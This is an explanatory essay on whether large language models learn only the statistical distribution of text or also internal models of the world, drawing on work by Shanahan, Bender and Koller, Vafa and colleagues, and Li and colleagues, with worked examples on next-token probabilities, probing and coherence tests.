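# Statistical fluency and world models in large language models, and why people confuse the two

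## What a language model is trained to do, and the claim about it

A large language model is a computer program that estimates which piece of text is likely to come next. Developers make one by adjusting the numerical weights that connect simple arithmetic units in an artificial neural network until the network predicts a very large collection of writing well. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built on such models. They answer questions, write essays and computer code, and hold conversations in prose that readers find hard to tell from a person's.

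One claim about this fluency is that a language model has learned only which words tend to follow which, and nothing that corresponds to the world the words describe. According to this claim, people misjudge the model because every fluent speaker they had met before was a human who knew at least something about the world. Researchers dispute most of this, and the dispute is hard to follow without knowing roughly how the training works.

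### Predicting the next token

A language model operates on tokens, which are whole words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list. Given a sequence of tokens, the model returns each listed token's probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) writes this probability as P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁), the probability of the token in position i given all the tokens before it. For example, a model might give the highest probability to "be" after "To be or not to".

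During training, the network receives the beginning of a passage and returns a probability for each possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the right answer, which is the token that came next in the text. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that token. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, one third gives 1.10, and 0.01 gives 4.61. An optimisation algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, and repeats this over a corpus that often runs to trillions of words. The calculation does not check whether the text is true, so if the corpus contains a false sentence, the loss falls when the network gives that sentence's tokens higher probabilities.

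A model small enough to work out by hand shows how such a procedure yields fluent text. Suppose the whole corpus is these five sentences:

- Paris is the capital of France.
- Rome is the capital of Italy.
- Madrid is the capital of Spain.
- Paris is the largest city in France.
- Rome is the largest city in Italy.

A simple model could predict each word from only the word before it, using shares of the counts as probabilities. Two of the five sentences begin with "Rome", so "Rome" has a probability of 2/5 as the first word. "Is" always follows a city's name, and "the" always follows "is". "Capital" follows "the" three times and "largest" follows it twice, so their probabilities after "the" are 3/5 and 2/5. "France", "Italy" and "Spain" each follow "of" once, so each has a probability of 1/3 after "of".

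The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words. For "Rome is the capital of Spain", that is 2/5 × 1 × 1 × 3/5 × 1 × 1/3, or 0.08. The true sentence "Rome is the capital of Italy" has the same probability. This model generates a false but grammatical sentence 64 per cent of the time, and it never generates a false sentence that is ungrammatical.

Unlike ChatGPT, the toy model looks back only one word, which causes its errors. In its training text, the only word that follows "Rome is the capital of" is "Italy". If the model took account of the whole sentence so far, the probability of the true sentence would rise from 0.08 to 0.2, and the loss on it would drop from 2.53 to 1.61. Training to reduce the loss therefore favours a model that connects Rome with Italy.

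Counting works only for short sequences. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of ten tokens, and almost none of them occur in any corpus. A neural network computes probabilities from its weights instead of looking up counts, so it can give sensible values to sequences that nobody has written before. In the transformer, the design that nearly all current models use, each token starts as a list of numbers, and each layer of the network revises that list based on the other tokens. Much of the disagreement is about what these intermediate numbers represent, if anything.

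Even a model that matched its training corpus exactly would produce some false sentences. If three out of four writers in the corpus named Sydney as the capital of Australia, the model would give "Sydney" a probability of 0.75.

To produce text, a program picks one token from the distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. It can always pick the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or it can draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. At a temperature of 0.5, the toy model's 60 per cent for "capital" becomes 69 per cent. Top-p sampling discards the least likely tokens and draws from the rest. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against confusing the distribution a model has learned with the samples a user sees. The bland,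 cautious tone of many chatbots, for instance, comes largely from choices about sampling, instructions and later training.

### How the fluency grew

Counting models like the toy date back to Claude Shannon's work in the mid-twentieth century. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) compares one with four later systems by showing how each continued the words "The meaning of life is". The counting model is a 3-gram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, and it was trained on a single novel, *Moby-Dick*. The second system is a recurrent neural network, the leading type of model before transformers.

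| Model | Date | How the continuation begins |
|---|---|---|
| 3-gram model | mid-20th-century method | "gulped and gone, bleeds with keenest anguish at the same muteness of humanity" |
| Recurrent neural network | 2011 | "the tradition of the ancient human reproduction" |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | "something simple that has nothing to do with who we are" |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | "a mystery to us all, and a question that will never be answered" |
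| GPT-4 | 2023 | "subjective and varies greatly depending on personal beliefs, values, and experiences" |

GPT-2 is the first model in the table to write grammatically, although its passage soon drifts into the remark that "people are just machines". Mahowald and colleagues judge that a reader could plausibly mistake the GPT-3 and GPT-4 answers for a person's. The table illustrates the history but is not a controlled comparison, because it has one sample per model and the models differ in size, training text and, for GPT-4, the kind of training. The prompt also tests fluency better than knowledge, because nobody can look up the answer.

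### What developers add after prediction

Current systems no longer rely on text prediction alone. The first stage, pretraining, produces a base model that continues text plausibly but, as Millière and Buckner note, does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train the network further on examples of requests with good replies, then on human rankings of its replies, and, in fields such as mathematics and programming, on rewards for results that a program can check. These steps change the same weights that pretraining set, so Lin rejects the common picture of post-training as a removable filter over an unchanged model. Companies also add software that can treat part of the model's output as a command to search the web or run a calculation, then add the result to the text that the model continues. In one older example that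 Lin gives, GeneGPT, which connected the coding model Codex to genomics databases, scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The model still predicts the next token at each step, but post-training has changed the probabilities it assigns, and the added software can act on the tokens it produces.

### Four propositions

The claim about language models runs together four statements that need separate support:

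1. Developers train the models on the distribution of text.
2. What the models learn is that distribution.
3. No model of the world goes with it.
4. People have no intuition for a speaker of this kind.

Both defenders and critics accept the statement about training, so long as it refers to pretraining. Problems arise when people infer what a model learned from how it was trained. Millière and Buckner call one version of this inference the "redescription fallacy". Because pretraining minimises the error in predicting tokens, someone concludes that the model only predicts tokens, and therefore cannot reason or do anything else sophisticated. This inference ignores post-training and treats the training objective as a full description of the resulting system.

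Whether a network learns the distribution of its training text is an empirical question. Nobody knows the true distribution of English, so Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?*, made up a language whose distribution they could set. Its sentences were the numbers from zero to two million, written out in words. They drew a tenth of these numbers according to a known rule, used them to train small models from scratch, each with about 6.3 million weights, and compared the learned probabilities with the true ones.

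The models wrote malformed numbers less than 1 per cent of the time. They matched the distribution closely when a number's probability was clear from its wording, as when the probability rose and fell in a cycle of ten and so depended on the final digit. When the probability depended on whether the number was divisible by 3, which no single word reveals, they learned a rough approximation that missed the pattern. They also gave too much probability to short numbers such as "one" that often occur inside longer ones. Results from models this small are weak evidence about what the largest can do, but the experiment does show that a model can write well-formed numbers and still get their probabilities wrong.

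Developers deliberately widen the gap in post-training. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, distinguish estimating a distribution from predicting a good response. In their coin-toss example, a model of what people write should return "heads" as often as people write it, while a model of the coin should return it half the time. A model trained to give good responses doesn't have to do either, because it can put nearly all its probability on one acceptable answer. Wagner and Abend argue that researchers often misread their own results because they assume these probabilities should be similar.

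Even if a model had learned the distribution of text perfectly, it might still have a model of the world. People mostly write "Italy" after "Rome is the capital of" because Rome is the capital of Italy, so the facts help shape the statistics. A network might reproduce those statistics by storing common wordings or by representing some of the facts behind them. To get the distribution right for statements about whether numbers outside the training set are divisible by 3, a model would have to learn something about the numbers and not just their names. Anyone who claims that language models lack a world model therefore needs a further argument, either about what text cannot convey or about what networks are found to contain.

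The statement about human intuition is about people, so it could be true even if language models had excellent models of the world. Mahowald and colleagues distinguish knowing a language's rules and patterns from being able to use language in the world. They write that our heuristics for judging a fluent speaker "are broken" because we formed them by dealing with other humans.

### Who has made the claim

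The philosopher and computer scientist Murray Shanahan stated the part about distributions most fully in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), which describes language models as "generative mathematical models of the statistical distribution of tokens" in public human text. Someone who enters "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and receives "Neil Armstrong" has, in an important sense, asked which words are most likely to follow that sequence in the corpus, rather than asked about the Moon. The model completes "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire" by the same operation, though the first answer is a historical fact and the second is a fact about a novel.

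Shanahan concludes that a bare model, without the software around it, does not "really" know anything. Knowing that "Burundi" is a likely word after "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. That seems right, but it leaves open whether a network that predicts the word so reliably has also come to represent the geography. Shanahan grants that training may have produced unexpected internal mechanisms, and that a model can encode knowledge as an encyclopedia does, including everyday knowledge that no encyclopedia captures. But he argues that the bare model cannot check its words against an external reality, and so lacks what belief requires. A model could lack belief in this sense and still have a good deal of internal structure that matches the world, so Shanahan's paper supports the third proposition less than readers often suppose.

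He calls it a serious mistake to apply the intuitions people use with each other to these systems without reflection. For instance, a model does not answer as an average person would, because its distribution comes from the writing of an enormous population with expertise in many fields.

Shanahan's account is weakest today in its treatment of post-training. He imagines a politician, Boris Frump, whom half the public reveres and half reviles. A base model would complete "Boris Frump is a" with praise or abuse, but after training on human ratings it might complete it with "well-known politician". He concludes that the result is still a model of the distribution of human language, only "slightly skewed". That description was reasonable when he revised the paper in February 2023, but it is harder to defend for systems that have since had long training on rewards for correct results.

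Shanahan has also objected to how others use his paper. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he denies that he meant to reduce chatbots to "just" next-token predictors, and says he was asking when words such as "belief" are appropriate. He describes a series of systems, from the bare model to the chatbot and then to models with images, tools and finally a body, and holds that "belief" needs fewer caveats at each step. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) likewise defines a language model by the statistical distribution of tokens, but describes contemporary models as "surely more than" stochastic parrots.

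That phrase comes from Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper largely about the environmental impact of large models, the biases in their training data and the harms of synthetic text. It predates ChatGPT, and GPT-3 was among the largest models it discussed. The paper describes a language model as stitching together sequences of linguistic forms from its training data, using probabilities about how they combine but "without any reference to meaning". Bender and colleagues add that this can seem counter-intuitive because people tend to find meaning and intent in any text in their own language, whatever produced it.

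"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is also much more direct than Shanahan about the world. It denies that the text a language model produces is based on "any model of the world", an intention to communicate, or a picture of what the reader is thinking. The reason given there is that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, and that the machine has no ability to do so. This bears on intent and on the reader, but not obviously on whether a network could build a model of geography or chess from text. For that, the paper depends on an earlier premise, that the training data contain only linguistic form and give no access to meaning. The premise comes from Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's 2020 argument about an octopus that learns language by eavesdropping. The passage also doesn't define a "model of the world", so it is hard to know what evidence would count against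 the denial.

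## What would count as a model of the world

To check whether a language model contains a model of the world, we first have to decide what would count as one. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) points out that the term lacks a precise definition. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) describe heated conversations in which it wasn't clear what people were arguing about. Recent attempts to define the term build on the idea of a state, meaning the facts about a situation that determine what can happen next.

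### States and what depends on them

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as a set of possible states and a mapping φ that assigns a state φ(x) to each input x. An output y fits the world model if it depends only on the state, so that y = g(φ(x)) for some function g. Two inputs that map to the same state must then have the same output, even if the inputs look different.

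What belongs in the state depends on what someone wants to predict. Suppose the input is a list of moves in noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). In one game, crosses takes the top-left corner, noughts the centre and crosses the bottom-right corner. In another, crosses takes the same two corners in the opposite order. Both games produce the same board, which is enough to work out what can happen next but not where crosses started. In chess, a diagram of all the pieces isn't always enough to work out even the legal moves, because a king that has moved and come back to its square may no longer castle.

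This definition describes the structure of a game or a street network. To determine whether a trained neural network contains a counterpart to that structure, Li and colleagues divide the network in two at some layer. The first part turns the input into a list of numbers, and the second part turns those numbers into an output. The network contains a world model if a simple function of the numbers in the middle gives a simplified picture of the world. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner might turn camera images of a living room into motor commands, and a simple function of the numbers in the middle might give its position on a floor plan.

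We can combine the two accounts and define a world model as an internal structure whose states correspond to states of the thing described, and which the system uses to make predictions and answer new questions.

The idea of a world model is much older than the neural networks that might have one. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik called the power to predict events one of the most fundamental properties of thought. It lets people design a safe bridge, he observed, instead of building one haphazardly and waiting to see whether it collapses. He divided this kind of reasoning into translating an outside process into symbols, deriving further symbols from them, and translating the result back into actions or expectations.

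For Craik, a model is a physical system with "a similar relation-structure to that of the process it imitates". It doesn't have to look like the original. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor used pulleys and levers to add up oscillations of different frequencies, and their sum followed the rise and fall of the water. Craik suggested that an organism carrying a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives in its head and choose the best. Li and colleagues set a weaker requirement, asking only that a network represent the current state and leaving the effects of actions for later work.

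Robotics researchers stay closer to Craik. In *World Models*, a survey of the field, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) write a world model as p(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ), the probability of the next state, the next observation and the reward, given the current state and the agent's action. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber presented an influential version in *World Models* (2018). They trained a large network to compress and predict what happens in a game-like environment, then trained a much smaller network to act with its help.

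In systems like these, engineers decide which component is the model. No one has designed such a component into a language model, so the question is whether training has produced one. The two uses of the term also don't always apply to the same system. Li and colleagues note that a learned simulator needn't contain a world model in their sense, because a network might predict the next observation well without any simple representation of the state. Some uses are wider still. *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026), the AI company World Labs' own classification, also counts planners, which output actions, as world models.

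By the late 1980s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on internal models because "the world is its own best model", as Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts. His approach suits a robot that can look again whenever it needs to. A language model without tools or sensors can't do this, so it can only keep track of a situation using the text and whatever it computes from the text.

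### Four tests

Four tests for a world model follow from these definitions, and passing each later one generally supports a stronger conclusion:

1. Decoding: a simple function can read the state from the system's internals.
2. Use: changing that internal state changes the output in the way the new state would.
3. Coherence: the system treats two descriptions of the same state alike and two different states differently.
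4. Transfer: on a new task that depends on the same states, the system's answers follow those states.

A system need not meet these criteria in order. Decoding and use concern a system's internal states, while researchers can check coherence and transfer from its behaviour alone. A system might behave coherently even if no simple function can decode its internal states.

Researchers usually test decoding with a probe, a simple predictor trained on the network's internal activations. The probe has to be simple because a complicated one could work out the state by itself from almost any record of the input. Even a simple probe can succeed just because the input already shows the state. In noughts and crosses, for example, every mark stays where the player put it, so the odd-numbered moves give the positions of the crosses and the even-numbered ones give the noughts. In Othello, a move can flip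 discs already on the board, so the list of moves alone doesn't show who holds each square. Li and colleagues call a world model "learned" only if the same kind of simple function can't read it directly from the input, and "emergent" only if such a function can't read it from the output either.

Critics think decoding proves little on its own. Marcus writes in *muddles about models* that knowing a network's activations correlate with where cities are "is no substitute for a map". His objection is reasonable, because a network could hold the right information in one group of units and compute its answer from another. The use test addresses this possibility through interventions, in which researchers deliberately change the activations. Li and colleagues give the example of a 2017 network, trained on Amazon reviews, with a single unit that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Fixing that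 unit at one value or another made the network generate favourable or unfavourable text.

The history of astronomy illustrates why researchers test transfer. Johannes Kepler could predict the paths of the planets from geometric patterns such as the ellipse, but those patterns didn't explain the orbits or extend to other problems. Isaac Newton's laws predicted the same orbits and also described forces. Vafa, Chang and colleagues look for a similar difference by giving a trained model a new task with very few examples.

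The simplest version of the test assigns 0 or 1 at random to each state, shows the model some inputs with the right labels, and records how it labels other inputs. This is repeated with many random assignments. There is often no correct label for a state that the examples left out, so the test compares the model's answers with one another instead of scoring their accuracy. If the model has learned the states, it should give the same label to two inputs in the same state ("respecting state") and often give different labels to inputs in different states ("distinguishing state"). A probe can't replace this test, because it may be possible to read several different ways of dividing inputs into states from the same activations, and the probe doesn't show which one the model uses on a new task.

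### Tables, phrasebooks and maps

Kelvin's machine passes most of these tests within its narrow subject, but a printed tide table does not. A reader could work out the phases of the moon from a year of hourly water heights at one harbour, since the tides are largest around new and full moon, so a table of those heights passes the decoding test. But the table doesn't use the moon's phase to produce its entries, and changing the entry for noon on 3 March leaves all the others the same. The table also can't be used to predict the next year's tides or those at another harbour. Changing one pulley setting on the machine changes the whole predicted curve, and with new settings the machine can predict another harbour's tides. The table's entries agree with each other because whoever made it had a model of the tides, but the table doesn't contain that model.

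A tourist's phrasebook is closer to the popular picture of a language model. It has a grammatical sentence for asking the way to the station, and perhaps some likely replies, but not the location of any station. A reader can learn a few general facts from it, such as that people in the country travel by train. But it has no representation of the particular town or conversation the tourist is in, so it has no state to use, and it has no entry for a question the compiler didn't foresee.

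A lookup table is harder to classify. Noughts and crosses has about 550,000 possible sequences of moves, which lead to only 5,478 different boards. A programmer could store the resulting board for every sequence, and the program's outputs would always be correct and coherent. Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game, because they care about how a system works as well as how accurate it is. The transfer test supports their judgement. If someone labels one sequence "noughts can win next move", the table provides no way to extend the label to another sequence that ends in the same position.

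Accurate behaviour is better evidence of a world model when there are too many possible cases to store. A table of every possible chess game is far too large for any computer, so a program that is always right about new games must be using a method that needs less storage than looking them up.

A subway map gets distances wrong, and often directions, but it keeps the order of the stations and the connections between lines. A map does nothing by itself, so the system to test is a passenger who relies on one. If someone swaps two station names on the map, the passenger gets off at the wrong station, which shows that the passenger is using the map. If "two stops after the museum" and "one stop before the harbour" lead to the same point on the map, the passenger will treat them as the same place. When a line closes, the passenger can plan another route. But the passenger may well be wrong about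 which two stations are closest on foot.

The map models the connections well but the distances poorly. Craik allowed for this by requiring a model to work like its original only "in the aspects under consideration at any moment". The same qualification applies to language models. Li and colleagues suspect that a general-purpose system will contain at most "local" world models, each of which works for only some inputs. They add that a network may combine a world model with heuristics, rules of thumb that give right answers on familiar cases without representing what makes those answers right.

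### Why correct next moves are weak evidence

Checking whether the next token is legal or sensible is a natural test for language models, since they produce one token at a time, but it can be misleading. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a game it calls cumulative Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven upright columns until the grid is full, even if somebody gets four in a row. The only illegal move is to choose a full column, so the state is the number of discs in each column.

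Suppose the grid has 1,000 rows and a player chooses columns at random without looking at the grid. Each column can contain anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, which gives 1,001⁷ possible states. In 1,000⁷ of these, or 99.3 per cent, no column is full and any choice is legal. When one column is full, six of the seven choices are still legal. If we count every state equally, a random choice is illegal only once in 1,001 times.

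This near-perfect score comes from the height of the grid. On an ordinary board with six rows, the same player would be sure of a legal move in only 34 per cent of states. Even on the tall grid, the player would almost never finish a game without an illegal move, because all 7,000 moves are legal only if exactly 1,000 fall in each column. The probability of that is about one in a hundred billion.

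Vafa, Chen and colleagues prove that a model which allows exactly the legal next tokens in every state also gets every longer sequence right. The proof doesn't cover a model that is right 99 per cent of the time, which may make its mistakes in just those situations where the state matters. Next-token tests miss these mistakes because many different states allow the same next token. In the tall game, 10²¹ states allow the same seven moves. Ordinary text is often like this. In a detective story, "She opened the" can continue with "door" whoever the murderer is, and an error about the murderer may only show up chapters later.

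The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about formal languages, shows how to look for such confusions. It applies to worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, which computer scientists call deterministic finite automata. Two beginnings lead to different states exactly when some continuation is legal after one but not the other. Researchers can therefore identify the states from legal sequences alone, without seeing a board.

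The continuation that separates two states can be long. For example, two tall grids might be identical except that the third column has 10 discs in one and 990 in the other. A player can drop ten more discs into that column in either grid, but an eleventh is legal only in the grid that started with 10. No shorter sequence of moves distinguishes the grids, and of the nearly two billion possible sequences of eleven moves, only the one that puts every disc in the third column does.

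They use the theorem to define two measures of coherence. Sequence compression tests pairs of beginnings that lead to the same state. The model fails on a pair if it accepts a continuation after one beginning but rejects it after the other. Sequence distinction tests beginnings that lead to different states, comparing the continuations that really separate those states with the ones the model treats as separating them. Recall is the share of the real separating continuations that the model also treats as separating. Precision is the share of the model's separating continuations that really do separate the states. Because neural networks give every token at least a tiny probability, the researchers have to choose a threshold, such as 1 per cent, above which a token counts as accepted.

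Both measures are necessary, as the random Connect-4 player shows. It accepts every continuation from every position, so it never treats two routes to the same board differently and gets a perfect compression score. But it never treats two different boards differently either, so its recall on distinction is zero. A system that stored every game separately would distinguish different boards, but it would also treat the same board as different when it was reached by different routes. The continuations tested also need to be long enough. One network trained on taxi routes scored 100 per cent on compression with single-token continuations and 50 per cent with longer ones.

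These measures require knowing all the states and rules beforehand. That is possible for a board game or a street plan, but nobody can write down the complete rules of a conversation about a marriage or a war. Vafa, Chen and colleagues acknowledge this as their main limitation, although they expect the idea to apply more widely. A rough version for ordinary language would describe one situation in two ways and check whether the model draws the same conclusions from both.

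### Grounding, belief and understanding

A system that passed all four tests might still lack other things that people associate with knowing about the world, such as grounding, which is the connection of words to the things they are about through perception, action or other contact. The rules of cumulative Connect-4 also apply to seven car parks with 1,000 spaces each, where cars arrive one at a time and never leave, so a perfect model of the discs is also a perfect model of the cars. Whatever makes it a model of discs must lie outside its structure, perhaps in how the system acquired it or what the system does with it. A system can also be grounded with hardly any model. A thermostat responds to the temperature of a room but represents nothing about the windows, the weather or the people.

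A world model doesn't have to be true either. As Gupta and Pruthi (2026) point out in *Beyond World Models*, people's mental models are models of their theories. Some of those theories are wrong, but an astronomer who believed that the sun and planets went round the Earth could still have a detailed, coherent model and predict where a planet would appear. A system can also produce a true sentence without a world model, as the toy model of five sentences does when it happens to pair Rome with Italy. Belief may require more than a world model. For Shanahan, it requires the ability to check one's words against an external reality, which a system could lack even if its internal states were accurate.

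Whether a world model amounts to understanding is more contentious. Gupta and Pruthi quote the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who wrote in 2023 that language models build complex enough models of the world that "to some extent, they do understand the world". Gupta and Pruthi disagree with this inference. They take a world model to be a representation of objects, their states and the rules by which the states change, and argue that a system could have all this and still miss what matters for understanding.

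Their main example is Douglas Hofstadter's imaginary computer made of dominoes that stand up again after they fall. To test whether 641 is prime, someone places 641 dominoes in an input line and knocks over the first. The falling dominoes test one possible divisor after another. If one divides 641, a signal runs down a line of dominoes called the divisor line. Otherwise, it runs down a different line. Suppose an observer asks why a certain domino in the divisor line never falls. A system that tracks every domino can answer that its neighbour never fell, and explain the neighbour the same way. A much better explanation is that 641 is prime, but a list of which dominoes are standing doesn't contain that fact.

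Gupta and Pruthi find the same gap in mathematics and physics. Someone can check that each step of a proof follows from the previous ones without seeing why the steps come in that order or which one contains the crucial idea. The mathematician Henri Poincaré thought that most people would not call this understanding. Someone can also picture electrons jumping between fixed orbits, as in Niels Bohr's 1913 theory of the atom, without knowing that Bohr proposed the jumps to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies. Karl Popper held that a person who doesn't know what problem a theory was meant to solve doesn't understand the theory.

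The best reply to these examples is that they use the wrong states. A model of the domino computer could include "the input is prime" as a state, which would supply the explanation missing from the list of dominoes. Gupta and Pruthi anticipate this reply. They object that it makes the idea of a world model circular and impossible to refute, because defenders of the idea could add another abstract state whenever a model failed to capture some piece of understanding.

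That objection is fair when someone adds the states after a failure, but it has less force when a researcher specifies them in advance. If a system represents whether the input is prime, a probe should be able to find that representation. Changing it from "prime" to "not prime" should make the system predict a signal in the divisor line. The same representation should also help with a domino computer with a different layout, or with a question about factors unrelated to dominoes. Any of these predictions could be false, so evidence could refute the claim that the system models primality.

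The answer works less well for Bohr. A model that included the puzzle about light and the failure of earlier theories would be a model of the history of physics as well as of atoms. The example shows that modelling atoms isn't enough for understanding Bohr's theory in Popper's sense. But the missing knowledge could belong to a model with a wider subject, so the example doesn't establish that this understanding requires something other than models.

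Gupta and Pruthi regard world models as an advance over surface correlations, and they don't claim that AI systems are unable to understand. Li and colleagues would rather avoid the word "understands" because they think it invites misunderstanding. They ask instead whether a network has a world model, which experiments can settle. This narrower question is also the relevant one for the claim that language models have learned only which words follow which. A network that tracked the positions on a board and used them to choose its moves would be a counterexample to that claim, even if people disagreed about whether it understood the game.

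## Whether text alone can teach a model of the world

Some arguments about language models rely on the fact that the training data are text, rather than on experiments. They conclude either that a model of the world can't come from text or that one must. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), researchers were split in a 2022 survey of the language-processing field, with about half agreeing that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

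The arguments are easy to confuse, but they have different conclusions. Some are about reference, the relation between the word "coconut" and coconuts, and others are about understanding. A system might lack both and still have a usable model of the world.

### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and writing to each other over a telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

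The octopus handles small talk well, because its replies only have to be coherent. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can't build one, since it doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" stands for. It replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did after similar messages, and A may well be satisfied. Finally, a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon with only a few sticks, and the octopus has no useful answer.

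The argument behind the story depends on how Bender and Koller define meaning. They take it to be a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) that match expressions with the communicative intents people use them to evoke. These intents are about something outside language, such as a window the speaker wants open. A system that learns only by predicting strings receives the expressions without the intents. They argue that it can't learn the relation from one side of the pairs, so it can't learn meaning, however much text it is trained on.

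This is a strong argument against a pure text predictor if we accept the definition. Bender and Koller limit it to such systems, and grant that photographs, records of interaction or labelled examples could supply some of what is missing. The argument applies only partly to current chatbots, because they are post-trained and often take images as input.

Bender and Koller also use the story to predict that the octopus will perform badly, but they treat two different failures as one. The octopus couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects, because it has never perceived one. Its silence about the bear has more to do with what A and B used to write about. If they had spent years discussing bears, sticks and knots, including what worked and what didn't, the octopus could have sent useful advice without being able to recognise a bear. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the emergency message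 in 2019, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots, trained on a great deal of writing about bears and tools, can give practical advice. The bear is therefore no longer a good example of what text can't teach, though the point about coconuts still holds.

Bender and Koller illustrate the same difficulty more clearly with an imagined model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without any record of what the programs do when they run. They say it would be unfair to ask this model to execute a program, because the code doesn't include information on how to execute it. Some colleagues objected that public code contains unit tests, short checks that state what output a function should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller agree that a learner could work out the meaning of Java from these tests if its developer had equipped it to identify and interpret them,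 but they count the tests as "partial grounding" in addition to form.

A unit test is still text, though. If text can pair programs with their results, it can also pair recipes with reports of how the dishes came out. It is an empirical question whether a network needs a developer to point out such passages or can learn to use them from their patterns, and we can't infer the answer from the premise that training text contains only form.

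Bender and Koller also cite research on children, who don't pick up a language from television or radio and seem to need an adult who is attending to the same thing. This is good evidence about how children learn, but children hear far fewer words than a language model is trained on. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, argue that it isn't obvious how to weigh the model's advantage in amount of text against its lack of senses, movement and feedback.

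### Dictionaries and the Chinese Room

Bender and Koller's argument draws on an older one by the psychologist Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Suppose you had to learn Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry would define one meaningless string with other meaningless strings, so looking up a word would only lead you to more words you didn't understand. Harnad thinks this would be difficult but possible for someone who already speaks another language, since people have deciphered ancient scripts by drawing on a first language and experience of the world. He thinks it would be impossible for someone with no first language.

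Harnad's premise is that when a system manipulates symbols only by their shapes, any meaning they have comes from the people who interpret them, as with the words in a book. He was writing about programs that follow explicit rules for combining symbols. He didn't count neural networks as symbol systems, and he proposed using them to connect basic words to sensory input. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes could then learn from a sentence what a zebra is.

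A language model trained only on text is a neural network without that connection, so it still has the problem even though it is a different kind of program. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes the problem as how an AI system's representations and outputs could be meaningful independently of anyone's interpretation.

But only some words need a sensory connection. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) points out that the regress stops once enough of the defining words are grounded, and examines how large that starting vocabulary has to be. If Harnad is right, text alone can't supply reference, but it may still supply much of the rest of a word's meaning. Suppose someone replaced every word in a dictionary with a number. The entries would still record how the words relate, and a reader who learned what a few hundred numbers stood for might work out many of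 the others.

John Searle's Chinese Room (1980) is a thought experiment about understanding. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines answering Chinese messages by following rules about the shapes of the characters. By assumption, his replies are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them, and he concludes that a computer following the same rules wouldn't either. *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) summarises his answers to two objections. Some critics say that the whole room understands Chinese even if the man inside doesn't, which Searle denies. Others would add cameras and microphones, but he says that these would supply "just more Chinese".

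Searle's premise is that manipulating symbols by shape is never enough for understanding. If he is right, perfect answers don't prove that a system understands, but his Chinese room still can't show that the system lacks a model of the world. If the messages sent into the room were requests for routes through a town, the rule books would have to produce correct routes every time, and any books of a manageable size would probably contain something that worked like a map. Searle's answer about cameras also conflicts with Harnad's hope that sensory connections would solve the problem, so people who cite both in a single argument against language models need to explain which of them is right about sensors.

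### Meaning from other words

A reader who sees "she peeled a drovel", "drovel juice" and "the drovels ripened early" will guess that a drovel is a fruit. A program could get partway to the same conclusion by detecting that "drovel" appears in the same places as "orange" and "plum". The distributional hypothesis, which the linguist Zellig Harris developed in 1954, is that we can infer the meanings of words from such patterns. *What Large Language Models Know* (2024) quotes J. R. Firth's well-known version from 1957: "You will know a word by the company it keeps!" Researchers have used the hypothesis to compute static word embeddings, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers. These embeddings now serve as a baseline for measuring what larger models add.

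The distributional hypothesis is about which words are alike, not which statements are true. Bender and Koller note that the distribution of words may differ from the distribution of things, and give four-legged dogs as an example. People seldom write that a dog has four legs, because everyone knows it, but they do mention it when a dog has three. A program that estimated the number of legs from how often each phrase occurred could get it badly wrong. To get it right, it would have to use other passages, such as a vet's description of how dogs walk.

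*What Large Language Models Know* blames the distributional approach for chatbots' false statements, and argues that even their true statements are true by accident because reference plays no part in how the models work. This goes too far, because facts such as Rome's being the capital of Italy help shape the statistics, and a system that is reliably right for this reason isn't just lucky. The essay is more convincing when it says that the models lack the means people use to check a claim, although tools for searching the web or running code now provide some.

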